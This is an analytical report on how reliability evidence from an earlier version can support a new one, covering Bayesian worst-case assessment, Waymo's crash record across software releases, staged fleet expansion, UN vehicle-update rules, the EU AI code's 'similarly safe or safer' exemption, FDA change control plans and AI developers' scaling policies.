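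Added protection gives some of the strongest evidence, because engineers can show from the design that B should fail only where A would have failed. There is still a small chance that the addition does harm, perhaps by interfering with the system it protects. Software tools that check a program against a formal specification can also compare the two versions, but the assessor must allow for errors in the tools. Evidence that B's developers used better methods is less direct, since it concerns what those methods usually produce.

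A new part can also meet its specification more reliably than the old one and still make the whole system worse, if the specification is wrong about what the system needs. Confidence in the part is therefore not enough to justify confidence in the system.

For a corrected program, the assessor can look at how often past corrections made matters worse. Littlewood and colleagues propose 50 percent as a cautious value for confidence that the new version is no worse than the old, reasoning that programmers who try to fix a fault succeed more often than they do harm. But Littlewood and Strigini had earlier noted large systems in which repairs became as likely to do harm as good, so 50 percent may not be cautious for an old and tangled program. Confidence of 50 percent also supports only a weak claim about B. If A fails once in 10,000 demands, this level of confidence gives an upper bound of about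 0.5 on B's probability of failure per demand before testing. The bound falls to 0.00055 if B certainly fails no more than once in 1,000 demands.

High confidence requires a long history of harmless changes. By the same formula that gave 11/12 for ten good systems in ten attempts, eight harmless changes out of eight would justify 90 percent confidence that the next will be harmless. To justify 99.9 percent, a manufacturer would need 998 out of 998. It would also have to know that none of those changes had reduced reliability, which could take years of service after each one.

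Assessors will therefore often have to rely on expert judgement. Bedford, Quigley and Walls (2006), in *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design*, warn that simply asking an expert for a probability does not produce an accurate one. An expert may have an interest in a particular answer, adjust an earlier estimate too little, give too much weight to memorable events, or combine several estimates inconsistently. Experts' interest in the answer is a serious problem here because they often work for the manufacturer. Bedford and colleagues recommend that the expert who gives the estimate should neither design the questions nor make the decision, though they acknowledge that this costs more.

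### Are worst-case assumptions too harsh?

Engineers may object that a method that always assumes the worst will reject good systems or require impractical amounts of testing. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how much more testing such a method can require. They start with a uniform prior, which treats every probability of failure from zero to one as equally likely. Under that prior, a program that has handled 4,602 demands without a failure has a 99 percent chance of handling the next 46. When they keep only a few broad facts about the prior and assume the worst about the rest, supporting the same claim takes between 39,000 and 47,000 demands without a failure.

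The old record does not always make up for this. In one scenario that Littlewood and colleagues describe, the assessor is 90 percent sure that B is no worse than A and wants to claim a failure probability of 0.000114. This takes 100,000 successful tests of B. An engineer who ignored A and used the ordinary formula for B alone would need about 40,000, at 99 percent confidence. With certainty that B is no worse, the comparison favours the old record, and 100,000 tests support a claim that would otherwise need about 175,000. (The comparison is loose, because one method gives an expected value and the other a confidence level.)

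Salako and Muhammad reply that the method is only as pessimistic as the assessor's stated beliefs allow. If it gives an absurd answer, the evidence offered so far has not ruled that answer out. An assessor who knows more can state more detailed beliefs, which bring the result closer to that of ordinary Bayesian inference. For example, ten tests or a modest limit on how bad the system can be will remove most of the absurdity from the bound of 0.1 for a new shutdown system.

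This reply is less helpful to an engineer whose good reasons for confidence are hard to express as probabilities. A related approach, robust Bayesian analysis, calculates both the best and the worst answers consistent with the stated beliefs. The gap between the two shows how much the conclusion depends on details that nobody has specified or justified.

Littlewood and colleagues accept that worst-case figures will sometimes be too cautious to use in a safety case, and suggest using the figures to check more optimistic claims. Suppose A fails once in 10,000 demands, and a supplier says that B will fail no more than once in 5,000. If the evidence shows only that B cannot fail more than once in 100, the supplier's figure requires about 99 percent confidence that B is no worse than A. A regulator can then ask what supports that confidence. If the supplier cites its history of harmless changes,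 that history should contain about 98 of them.

An assessor could also get a more favourable result by choosing a different form of the no-worse-than claim. Unconditional improvement supports much more confidence than the ordinary version, though the two sound almost the same. Salako and colleagues call it unethical and dangerous to choose between such claims by their results, and say the choice must depend only on evidence available beforehand.

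## How can a self-driving system build a record while its software keeps changing?

In a 2016 RAND study, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock estimated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they do no worse than the American average of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

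Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, has now driven about that far. It counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in five metropolitan areas. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) puts the growth at about 50 million miles a quarter, so the total probably passed 275 million in July and 320 million around the end of September. Other fleets are harder to judge because, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that volunteers its driverless mileage.

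Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that the car stays the same. Waymo has repeatedly changed its software while its cars accumulated miles, so its total mileage is spread across many related versions, and the newest has driven only a small part of it.

### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo's latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles. It sorts crashes into eleven types and compares them with human crashes in the same areas. Waymo's cars were in 79 percent fewer crashes with injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives reductions of 85 percent for suspected serious injuries and 96 percent for crashes at intersections.

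The company has since applied the same method to all 271.3 million miles. It found 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent below the human benchmark of 3.77. Crashes in which an airbag opened in any vehicle were also 82 percent below the human benchmark, and crashes with serious or fatal injuries were 95 percent below it. These figures count crashes regardless of who was at fault.

The benchmark comes from police reports and traffic counts for passenger vehicles on surface streets, with more weight on the districts where Waymo drives most. About a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74 percent. Waymo also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles but two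 crashed vehicles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's crashed vehicles with that human crash count would make an equally safe fleet look twice as dangerous.

The uncertainty depends on how many crashes there were. Waymo's percentages imply three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, where human drivers would have had about 58. At 95 percent confidence, the long-run average over the same distance could be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 such crashes, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 85 to 99 percent, even if the benchmark is exactly right. For intersection crashes with injuries, of which Waymo had 15 and the benchmark predicts 404, the same calculation gives a range of 94 to 98 percent.

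Some critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than drivers of the newest cars. Modern braking systems therefore explain little of the difference, but the objection about distraction still stands because drivers of new cars can be distracted too.

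The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US car insurers, found in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes than human drivers, counting crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the study covered about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, and that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4 percent higher than the human rate. The study included only 64 driverless Waymo crashes across all locations, so the Austin result must rest on very few.

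Nobody can yet judge fatal crashes separately, because at the average American rate 271 million miles would produce only about three deaths. *Data*, a news article about Waymo's service in Phoenix, describes a death in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and was hit by another car. Even if that were the only death, a fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have a 21 percent chance of one or none over that distance. One death also raises Kalra and Paddock's requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million. The national rate is a rough standard because it includes rural roads and freeways.

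### Adding up miles from different releases

When Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, the resulting crash rate is an average across those miles. It applies to the current release only if that release crashes about as often as the earlier ones, or less often.

Some evidence suggests that the rate has been steady. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Waymo's first comparison of this kind, at 7.1 million miles, found 80 percent fewer injury crashes. The figure was 79 percent at 56.7 million miles and 82 percent at 271.3 million. Waymo refined its benchmark between these comparisons, but the fleet's advantage persisted as its mileage grew nearly fortyfold.

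A fleet's cumulative crash rate rises slowly after a bad software update. Suppose a fleet drives 250 million miles with 0.67 injury crashes per million, then installs an update that triples the rate and drives another 20 million. The cumulative rate rises only to 0.77, and the reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers falls from 82 percent to 80. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Infobae that aggregate safety dashboards can work as public relations that play down unusual cases and minor incidents.

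Subtracting one cumulative total from the next shows recent driving more clearly. In Phoenix, Waymo reported 0.58 injury crashes per million miles up to December 2025 and 0.56 up to June 2026. Given the mileage at each date, that means about 12 injury crashes in the 23.5 million miles between, or 0.5 per million. Recent releases therefore seem to have done no worse there than earlier ones, but 12 crashes are too few to rule out a rate 50 percent higher than before.

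The most direct check is to count crashes after each update. Waymo has reported driving over 4 million miles a week. If an update goes to the whole fleet and leaves the injury rate unchanged, the cars should have about 11 injury crashes in the next four weeks, with less than a 5 percent chance of 17 or more. If the update doubled the rate, that chance would be about 86 percent, so four weeks would usually be enough to notice.

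The same check for crashes with serious or fatal injuries would need about 970 million miles, or more than four and a half years at that pace. By then the company would have replaced the software many times. Data on injury crashes can reveal a general decline much sooner, but an update might make severe crashes more common without affecting minor ones. For example, it could improve how the car follows traffic but make it fail to detect pedestrians lying in the road.

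Analysts also need to separate the effects of software from those of location. Waymo's injury rate is 0.86 per million miles in Los Angeles and 0.56 in Phoenix. If the company moved cars from Phoenix to Los Angeles, its overall rate would rise without any change in the software.

Sometimes a problem appears before any crash. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to correct how its cars behaved around construction sites. According to *Data*, federal records showed no Waymo crashes in Phoenix related to freeway construction, so the crash record alone would have given the company no reason to pause service there.

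*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* considers one possible reason the overall accident rate might stay constant even while the software learns. Many self-driving cars have a separate, simpler safety system that can, for example, bring the car to a stop. If this system catches most dangerous mistakes, small changes in the main driving software may have little effect on the accident rate. But the safety system faces different mistakes after each update, and it may catch fewer of the new ones. The paper also mentions an earlier finding that some self-driving accident rates had looked constant over time, but says this is not enough to justify assuming they will stay constant.

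### Releasing a new system in stages

Companies often introduce self-driving cars a few at a time, as airlines do with a new type of aircraft. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) shows how fast such a fleet can grow without exceeding a chosen risk of an accident in the next period.

The assessor begins with some confidence, P, that the system has no dangerous faults. This confidence has to come from simulation, closed-track tests and other evidence gathered before the cars go on the road. The fleet then drives a certain distance without an accident, and wants to drive k times that distance next. Let s be the chance that a faulty system would have survived the first distance. The chance of no accident in the next period is then

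[P + (1 − P)s^(k+1)] / [P + (1 − P)s]

The assessor does not know s, so the method uses whatever value gives the lowest answer. The required initial confidence, as Bishop and colleagues calculate it, is:

| Next distance compared with past distance | For a 90% chance of no accident | For a 95% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 3 times | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 10 times | 86% | 93% | 99% |
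| 100 times | 89% | 95% | 99% |

Past driving helps most if the next step is short. If the system is to drive a hundred times as far as it already has, the assessor needs almost as much confidence at the start as at the end.

In one of their examples, an assessor is 80 percent confident that an ordinary self-driving car will have no more than one accident in 100 million kilometres, and wants a 90 percent chance of no accident in each further period. Such a low rate adds almost nothing to the risk over the first million kilometres, so the assessor can treat it as zero. According to the table, the fleet can then drive three times as far as it has already driven.

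The company starts with one car, which covers 10,000 kilometres in a month. If it has no accident, the company can run three cars in the second month and nine in the third. By the end of the third month, the fleet has completed 13 car-months. If the company then stops expanding, the nine cars can drive for another 39 car-months, about four months and a week, with at most a 10 percent chance of an accident.

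The factor of three comes from assuming the worst case for the remaining 20 percent of doubt. In that case, the car has about a 60 percent chance of getting through the first period without an accident and a 22 percent chance (0.6³) of getting through another period three times as long. After an accident-free first period, the assessor's confidence that the car is good rises from 80 to 87 percent. The chance of no accident in the longer period is therefore about 0.87 + 0.13 × 0.22, or 90 percent.

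This protection does not cover the first month. Before the car has driven anywhere, the method guarantees only an 80 percent chance of no accident, so the decision to start driving depends entirely on evidence gathered beforehand.

Expansion also uses up the permitted distance faster. In another example, a company operates five self-driving vehicles in a restricted place, such as a mine, for two years without an accident. Given the company's initial confidence of 92 percent, the fleet may drive a further five times the distance it has already driven. Five vehicles would take ten years to do that, but if the company adds ten a month, the fleet will reach the limit in about ten months. Bishop and colleagues suggest adding three a month for the first year, which keeps the limit at least 15 months away and gives the company more time to react to bad news. As the larger fleet runs safely, the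 limit moves further into the future.

If a company adds the same number of cars to its fleet each month, the fleet's total distance grows with the square of time, so doubling the time quadruples the distance. A company whose initial confidence justifies driving another three times the distance already covered can therefore expect the next stage to take only as long as the first. This holds whether the factory makes ten cars a month or a thousand.

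Under this method, a single accident removes all confidence. That is reasonable for a new fleet but not for one that has driven hundreds of millions of miles, because even an acceptably safe car will eventually have an accident. Once accidents are numerous, ordinary statistics work well, as they do for Waymo's injury crashes. The number of deaths and serious injuries in Waymo's record falls between none and many, and Bishop and colleagues had no method yet for that stage.

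The second limit is that neither the system nor its use may change. Bishop and colleagues think that vehicles in mines and factories can meet this condition, but that ordinary self-driving cars can meet it only between upgrades. To carry evidence across an upgrade, a company needs a claim that the new version is no worse than the old one.

### Koopman's objection

Shortly after Bishop and colleagues published their method, Koopman argued in a talk, *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), that using accident-free driving to justify more driving exposes other road users to undue risk. He made the same objection to arguments that a system is "probably perfect", and to companies that release updates in phases and treat the absence of accidents as evidence of safety.

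A calculation supports his concern. Suppose a self-driving car kills someone once every 10 million miles, about nine times as often as an average driver. It would still have a 90 percent chance of driving a million miles without a death. A company that expands after such a run has learned little about how often its cars kill people, and the larger fleet will put more people at risk.

Every update brings the problem back. Suppose a company whose cars drive 4 million miles a week gives an update to one percent of them, which will drive 40,000 miles in the first week. Even if the update raises the injury crash rate to ten times Waymo's current rate, the chance of seeing an injury crash that week is only about 24 percent, so an uneventful week is very weak evidence that the update is safe. Releasing the update in phases does limit the harm, because 99 percent of the fleet is still running the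 old software.

Bishop and colleagues' method requires substantial confidence in the system before its first trip, so it does not rely on accident-free driving alone. They say that a company should not begin even a small trial without that confidence. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether anyone can justify a confidence figure such as 80 percent for a system that learned to drive from data. Bishop and colleagues doubt that the complex driving functions of an ordinary car could be free of faults. They think such confidence is more plausible for a simple safety monitor in a vehicle with a limited task, such as a monitor that brakes when a laser sensor detects an obstacle ahead.

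Koopman proposes building confidence in the safety case instead. The company states what must be true for the car to be safe, then checks those claims as the car operates. For example, a safety case might claim that the car detects a pedestrian at night in time to stop in all but one in a million encounters. If the company finds three late detections in 100,000 logged encounters, the claim is probably false, even if nobody was hurt. The company can then stop expanding and find out why the detections were late. After a software update, it can start by gathering new evidence for the claims the change might affect.

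This approach produces evidence much sooner than waiting for deaths, and it resembles how aviation learns from near misses. Koopman and colleagues have long advocated such continuous checking, and UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles, includes the same idea. But a safety case can leave out a hazard that nobody thought of. It is also hard to establish how closely measures such as near misses correspond to accidents. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* warns, for instance, against basing safety claims on a decline in the number of times a human driver takes over. It is better to use both kinds of evidence, with the safety case supporting the decision to begin and the accident record testing the safety case.

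Waymo says it uses a safety framework and a safety case to decide whether each software release is ready, then uses the crash comparison to check whether those methods work. A good crash record is therefore also evidence about how well the company judges its releases. The FAA reasoned similarly when it used the reliability of recent aircraft to decide how far to trust Boeing's plan for the 777.

### What the crash data leave out

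Even a large record can mislead if it lacks detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, published in August 2026, examines a safety monitor that either allows the car's planned movement or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. The study considers what happens if the log shows that a failure occurred but not which kind.

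Not knowing the type of failure makes no difference until the first failure occurs, but it can then make a very large difference. In one example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one wrong one. An assessor who does not know the type of failure calculates that roughly 10 billion more correct decisions would restore 95 percent confidence, while one who knows the type and accounts for both kinds of failure needs about 10 trillion.

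This is because the detailed record can contradict a belief that the vague record is consistent with. Suppose an assessor thinks a good monitor might occasionally raise a false alarm but would almost never miss a danger. A log that shows a missed danger is then strong evidence that the monitor is not a good one. A log that says only "one failure" is still compatible with a false alarm in a good monitor. In the most extreme case, the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor never makes one of the two mistakes, and no amount of further success restores confidence.

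Assessors who don't know the type of each failure can calculate the result for every possible combination of types and use the lowest. This avoids overstating the result but may leave them with a very weak claim. The examples assume extreme, worst-case beliefs, so they do not imply that a real monitor needs trillions of decisions. They do show that a company should record the type of each failure at the time, since it may be impossible to reconstruct later. If the monitor made the car brake, for instance, investigators have to simulate what would have happened without braking to find out whether the alarm was false.

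The results also apply only between significant software updates. The study therefore recommends that logs include the software version and driving conditions, so that an assessor can tell which decisions can be assessed together.

Public crash data fall well short of this. Axios reports that IIHS researchers had to discard about a quarter of the self-driving crash reports they obtained because the reports were duplicates, covered events off public roads, or didn't describe real crashes. The researchers sorted the reports by reading the written descriptions, a method that their study, *Rise of the machines*, calls unsustainable as fleets grow.

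### How vehicle rules treat updates

Most countries with large car industries, other than the United States and China, approve vehicle types under regulations agreed through the United Nations. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, covers software updates. A manufacturer must have an approved system for managing updates, track which software versions its vehicles use, and assess before each update whether it affects safety or anything regulators have approved. If an update affects an approved function, the manufacturer must return to the regulator, which can extend the existing approval or require a new one. The manufacturer can release other updates without asking the regulator.

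This resembles aviation's changed product rule and has a similar weakness, because the manufacturer is the first to judge what an update affects. It could miss an unchanged part whose failure has become more dangerous, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX's angle-of-attack sensor. The regulation also sets no minimum distance that an earlier version must have driven, and no method for deciding how much of that version's record counts towards the new version's.

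UN Regulation No. 157, also in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's supervision. In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed a draft regulation for automated driving in general, and the UN's vehicle-regulation forum was due to vote on it in June. The draft relies on a safety case, audits of the manufacturer's safety management, tests and monitoring in service. It is closer to Koopman's approach than to Kalra and Paddock's, because it does not make approval depend on a fixed number of accident-free miles.

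Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise self-driving vehicles and later change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation, so approval can depend on what happens in use. Since 2021, China has required manufacturers to get official approval before they use online software updates to add or change automated driving functions.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and need no federal approval to install new driving software. Some states, including California, require permits to operate driverless cars. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, can order a recall if it finds a safety defect, and the remedy is often another software update. In December 2025, for example, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses.

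American companies must report self-driving crashes to NHTSA, and the reporting form has included a field for the software version. But companies can claim that the version is confidential, and nobody publishes the miles driven with each one. If regulators required companies to publish both, outsiders could carry out the four-week check on injury crashes themselves instead of relying on a cumulative average to judge the latest release.

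## Which AI rules already let a new version rely on an old one?

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets a developer skip some outside checks on a new model if it appears no more dangerous than an earlier one. The FDA can approve future updates to AI medical devices in advance. Aviation regulators plan to start with less critical uses of AI. Some AI developers assess minor new versions less thoroughly than major ones. None of these arrangements requires the older version to have run safely for any set period.

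### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

General-purpose models can do many tasks, such as answering questions and writing software. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced ones, which it treats as posing "systemic risk". The code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to meet those duties. According to the European Commission, its safety chapter applies to only a few providers.

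The chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, normally requires a provider to assess a model's systemic risks in full before release. Four risks are always on the list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The provider can do less if it shows that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. A reference model must meet three conditions:

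- It was on the market before the chapter appeared, or it has completed the full assessment with acceptable results and the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, has received the report.
- The provider knows enough about it. The code assumes this for the provider's own models. For another company's model, the provider needs everything that a full assessment would require, including the model's parameters, the numbers set by training.
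- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

An older model can meet the first condition even if nobody has assessed it under the code, much as the 510(k) route accepts devices sold before 1976. The chapter's drafters named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models in 2025. All three were already on sale, so they could meet this condition.

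The code seems to prevent the long chains of comparison behind some hip implants. A model that skipped parts of the assessment has not completed it in full, so it probably cannot serve as the reference for the next one. However, the AI Office could read the wording differently.

The provider then compares the new model with the reference, separately for each risk:

1. It looks for ways the new model could cause the harm, and foresees none that is materially different.
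2. It runs quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The new model must score no higher than the reference on any of them, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard a small increase that does not materially raise the risk.
3. It knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has risen.

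The benchmark condition makes this route more useful for a smaller or cheaper model than for a new flagship, which will normally score higher than its predecessor. It also treats a less capable model as a safer one. That is reasonable if the worry is that a criminal will use the model to design a weapon, but less reasonable if the worry is mistakes, because a weaker model may make more of them.

The code does not specify how large a "negligible" margin can be. Suppose a provider runs ten benchmarks of 500 questions each, on which the reference model gets 60 percent right. If the two models' errors are unrelated, chance alone can produce a gap of six percentage points, so the provider might accept any increase up to that size. A new model that is really no better would pass all ten benchmarks about 78 percent of the time. A model that is four points better on every benchmark would pass only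 about 6 percent of the time, but one that is four points better on a single benchmark, such as a test of knowledge about biological weapons, would pass about 60 percent of the time. Using more questions per benchmark would narrow the margin.

The third condition depends on what the provider knows, and a provider that looks less carefully will know of fewer differences. By contrast, after the 737 MAX crashes, the Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended assuming that a change affects the whole aircraft until the manufacturer shows otherwise. Under the EU code, the provider must at least allow a safety margin for its uncertainty. The third condition also leaves out what the code calls affordances, such as the tools and computing power available to a model. If the new model can control a web browser and the reference model could not, the provider has to recognise this as a new risk scenario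 or as another reasonable ground for concern.

### What the provider can skip

If the model qualifies, the provider does not have to:

- bring in independent evaluators before release
- give independent evaluators free access to the model after release
- publish a summary of its report on the model
- update that report every six months, provided the model qualifies for every risk it has identified

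All of these would help people outside the company check its work. The provider must still monitor the model in use and send the AI Office a report that justifies its choice of reference and the comparison. But if the claim of similarity is wrong, independent evaluators are less likely to discover it.

A good argument for the exemption is that qualified evaluators are scarce. The drafters warned that hundreds of models could soon exceed the computing threshold above which the Act presumes systemic risk. Repeating outside tests on a smaller copy of an assessed model would leave evaluators less time for new and more dangerous models. The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself if it doubts the provider's justification.

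A model can become a reference as soon as the AI Office has received its report, even if the public has not yet used the model. Its service record matters mainly when it is bad. If an incident shows that the reference's risks are unacceptable, the provider has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped. Serious incidents and near misses involving a similar model are also grounds for updating the report. If several models depend on the same reference, one discovery about it can weaken the case for all of them.

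The code does ask providers to consider one kind of track record. When they set safety margins, they must allow for uncertainty in their assessments, for example by considering how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini had called for similar evidence about past safety claims.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, or on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.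 Some requests asked about independent evaluations and monitoring after release. A provider that had relied on a similar model would have to explain any missing evaluations.

In extreme cases, the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall models, a Commission spokesman said on 11 September after incidents involving OpenAI's agents (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would presumably also end a model's use as a safe reference, and providers would have to reconsider any models that relied on it.

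Outsiders may find it hard to learn how often providers use the exemption, since it also excuses them from publishing a summary. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects more generally that compliance still depends partly on providers' own criteria, and that nobody compels them to disclose choices such as when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. Companies that sign the code must record their key decisions and show them to the AI Office on request, which partly answers her objection but does not help the public. The choice of a reference model and the size of a negligible margin would belong in the taxonomy.

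### Planned updates to medical AI

Makers of AI medical devices often want to retrain them on new data. The FDA normally has to authorise each significant change separately, but under a predetermined change control plan it can approve a set of future changes when it approves the device. Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* describes the agency's final guidance of December 2024. The FDA replaced that guidance in August 2025 with *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

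Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* explains that a plan has three parts. The maker describes the changes it expects to make, says how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their likely effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release the covered updates without a new application for each, according to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*. Other changes may still need a new application.

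Suppose a program detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and the FDA-authorised version finds 90 percent of them. The plan might let the maker retrain it on more X-rays, provided each new version still finds at least 90 percent in a fixed test and raises no more false alarms than the authorised version. The maker would need to apply again if it wanted the program to look for tumours as well.

As with the hip implants, small losses could add up if the plan compared each update only with the one before. If the plan instead limited the total loss to two percentage points below the authorised version, the detection rate could not fall below 88 percent. Congress guarded against a similar drift between products when it created the legal basis for these plans in 2022. A company that cites such a device as a predicate in a 510(k) submission must compare its new device with the version that the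 FDA authorised, without the later changes under the plan.

Repeated attempts can also make a fixed test easier to pass. Suppose the test contains 200 collapsed lungs and a version must find 90 percent of them to pass. A retrained version that finds 88 percent of collapsed lungs in general use has about a 22 percent chance of passing by luck. If the maker tries five such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 70 percent. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh test cases.

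The FDA can approve a plan for updating a new device along with the device itself, before the device has been used in treating any patient. The 2022 law lets the agency require makers to notify it if a device does not work as intended under the plan, so experience with the device can lead to corrections. But the law does not require a period of successful use before the first update.

Recall data suggest that experience from a device's early use would be informative. A study in *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2025 found that 60 of 950 FDA-authorised AI devices had accounted for 182 recalls, and that more than 40 percent of those recalls came within a year of authorisation. A maker that updates its device in the first few months may therefore be building on a version whose faults are still unknown. The figures cover AI devices in general, so they do not show whether devices with change control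 plans are recalled more or less often.

### AI in aircraft

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out how the agency intends to develop methods for approving AI, but does not itself excuse manufacturers from any work. It distinguishes AI that finishes learning before it enters service from AI that continues to learn afterwards. When learning finishes before service, the service record belongs to an identifiable version, and engineers can examine what changed in the next one. A system that keeps learning may have changed since its record was collected.

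The FAA plans to proceed incrementally. It wants to gain experience with AI where a failure would do less harm, then use that experience when it considers more critical applications. McCormick and colleagues' proposal to try new technology on a pilotless crop-sprayer follows the same reasoning. Of the arrangements here, the FAA's plan is closest to aviation's traditional practice, because regulators would use experience in service to help decide what to consider next.

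But that experience would be more useful for learning what can go wrong than for estimating how often it will. If 100 small aircraft each flew 500 hours a year with an AI system advising their pilots, they would accumulate only 250,000 hours in five years, far too few to support a claim of one dangerous error in a billion hours. The system might also make different errors on an airliner, where the traffic, equipment and crew's tasks differ.

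The European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed detailed guidance on trustworthy AI in November 2025. The agency also began with systems that assist people or work alongside them, and left more autonomous ones for later. Both agencies' approaches need time between steps for problems to appear, and one of Hayes and Skogstad's experts feared that AI developers would not allow that time.

### Developers' own rules

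AI developers also decide for themselves when a new model needs a full assessment. A version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in October 2024, and that the company has since replaced, required one when a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to receive a comprehensive assessment. A model met that definition if it had at least four times the effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods, or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques had accumulated.

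Anthropic applied these rules to Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, only about eleven weeks after it released Claude Opus 4. In an addendum to Claude Opus 4's system card, the public report on that model's abilities and safety tests, the company said the new model had reached neither limit. The policy therefore did not require a comprehensive assessment, but Anthropic voluntarily reran some of the tests and kept the same level of safeguards.

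Anthropic compared each model with the last one to receive a comprehensive assessment, so small steps could not continue indefinitely without a new one. Three releases that each increased effective compute by 60 percent would together exceed the fourfold limit. The six-month limit also covered improvements that added little compute. Neither limit depended on how safely the earlier model had behaved in use.

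Other companies could adopt a similar exemption through the EU code. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, published an example safety framework with a section on similarly safe or safer models.

Some frameworks also compare a model with its competitors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 said the company might relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed and to acknowledge the decision publicly. Such "marginal-risk" clauses are based on the idea that releasing a dangerous model adds little risk if people can already use another one.

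On 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed these clauses with companies that had signed the code. It would accept the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict requirements for evidence, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. That caution is sensible, since a model can be no worse than its competitors and still be unacceptably dangerous. If ten companies each add risk equal to 10 percent of the first model's, the total doubles, although each company could call its own contribution small.

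Comparisons between companies are also technically difficult. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risks, and that they have given less consistent attention to trusted access programmes, which can change a model's risks. Such a programme might give selected researchers a less restricted version of a model. The public version would then be a poor reference for the researchers' version, even if both had identical parameters.

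### Similar test scores are not a service record

Two models can get similar test scores and still cause harm at very different rates in use. Suppose an old model has handled a billion requests and caused ten serious incidents, or one per 100 million requests. Both it and its successor pass all 2,000 cases in a safety test. The new model's result shows only, with 95 percent confidence, that it fails less than once in about 670 similar cases. If it caused a serious incident once in 100,000 requests, a thousand times as often as the old one, it would still have a 98 percent chance of passing the test.

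More realistic tests would help, particularly if they focused on situations where incidents had occurred. But the old model's incident rate would still be a poor guide if the changes had made rare failures more common, or if people used the new model differently. The EU code covers differences in risk scenarios and tendencies as well as benchmarks, but it still lets a provider choose a reference model that has no service record.

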